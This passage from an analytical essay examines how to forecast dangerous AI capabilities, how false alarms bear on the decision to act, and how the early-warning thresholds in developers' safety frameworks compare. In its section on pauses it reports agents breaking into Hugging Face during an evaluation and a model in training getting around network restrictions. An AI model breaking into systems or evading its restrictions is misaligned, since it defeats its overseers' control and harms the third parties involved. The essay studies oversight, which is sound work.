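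The tester can avoid much of this by forecasting the ability instead of the harm it might do. Tighter security and restricted access reduce harm without stopping the ability from forming, so she can still count the event. She should date the ability from the developer's first internal measurement, because a response to an alarm can also prevent a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The sample forecast counts only public releases, so it would miss a jump in a model like that.

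Some responses to an alarm, such as halting the run or removing data, stop the ability from appearing. A forecaster can allow for this by stating in advance that her forecast is void if training doesn't continue as planned. She has to publish the void forecasts along with the rest, because if all her alarms end up void, she hasn't shown that the indicator works. In small, harmless models, a researcher can let every run continue after the alarm, as Howe did, but nobody should continue a dangerous frontier run just to find out whether the alarm was right.

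### When to act on an alarm that is probably false

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while the precaution costs C whether or not the event comes. The precaution is therefore cheaper on average when

p > C/L

If the precaution costs a twentieth of the loss and would prevent all of it, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss exceeds 5%. If it would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold doubles to 10%.

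The earlier example had 1,000 windows with 20 jumps and 114 alarms, 16 of which were correct. The next table compares three policies over those windows when L is 20C.

| Policy | Cost of precautions | Losses not prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 400C | 400C |
| Act on every alarm | 114C | 80C | 194C |
| Always act | 1,000C | 0 | 1,000C |

Acting on every alarm costs less than half as much as never acting, even though about six in seven alarms are false. This result depends on the ratio of the precaution's cost (C) to the loss (L). The probability of a jump is 14% after an alarm and about 0.5% without one, so the indicator can affect the decision only if C/L is between these two probabilities. A precaution that costs a thousandth of the loss is always worth taking, while one that costs a fifth of it is not worth taking even after an alarm.

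Companies have already acted on uncertain evidence of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also write that policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

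The table leaves out alarm fatigue. If staff start ignoring half the alarms, the total rises from 194C to 297C, which is still less than the total for never acting. How quickly staff tire probably depends on how often the alarms come. An indicator with a 10% false-alarm rate per quarter would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years, which seems tolerable. Watching many indicators would make false alarms much more frequent.

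Pauses are also expensive. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident and early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in an unreleased model, Astra, as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that new monitoring for its most capable training runs uses about 20% more computing power. In September, after a model in training got around the company's network restrictions, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11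 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

A developer can keep such costs down by matching its response to the probability that an alarm is correct. If extra tests cost a five-hundredth of the loss and a pause costs a tenth, the tests are worthwhile above 0.2% and the pause above 10%. If the base rate is as uncertain as the one from the release record, an alarm's precision could be anywhere from 2% to 83%. Extra tests would be worthwhile across that range, but a pause might not be.

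### Early warning thresholds in developers' frameworks

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Google DeepMind's comes closest to an early warning system. When introducing it, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to be warned before a model reached a dangerous level of ability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these levels Critical Capability Levels. An "alert threshold" below each one is supposed to show that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. The company doesn't give a figure for the distance between the two, which it calls the safety buffer. The company fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine its case that the risk is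 acceptable. It may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the buffer.

If a model sets off an alert but turns out to be far from the critical level, Google DeepMind may change the alert threshold. This is sensible for a company that wants fewer false alarms, but unless someone records the false alarm, outsiders can't learn how often the system is wrong. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the framework's latest version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

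Anthropic used to rely on fixed levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months. If time horizons double every 89 days, they grow about fourfold in six months, so a safety margin meant to last between reports six months apart would have to allow for at least that much growth. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

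Anthropic's policy contains one numerical threshold that outsiders could test. The company will consider AI research "dramatically" accelerated if overall AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic is too uncertain to settle whether progress has doubled. Ho's team also used a doubling as its threshold and had a 38% false-alarm rate, which is a reason to be careful with any rule of this kind. For other thresholds, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed them, so nobody can fix the rules beforehand and test them.

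OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI describes a growing set of automated tests that can keep pace with frequent model updates, supplemented by experts' "deep dives". According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, the document does not give details of the tests. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

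None of the three companies' frameworks gives a false-alarm rate. Each company could publish a record of every alert it has had, with the date and whether the model or its successor then reached the critical level. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows what such a record might contain. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that it had. The warning was correct and gave OpenAI several weeks to prepare before it was sure. But the model already existed and may already have had the ability when OpenAI gave the warning, so there may have been no lead time before the ability itself appeared.
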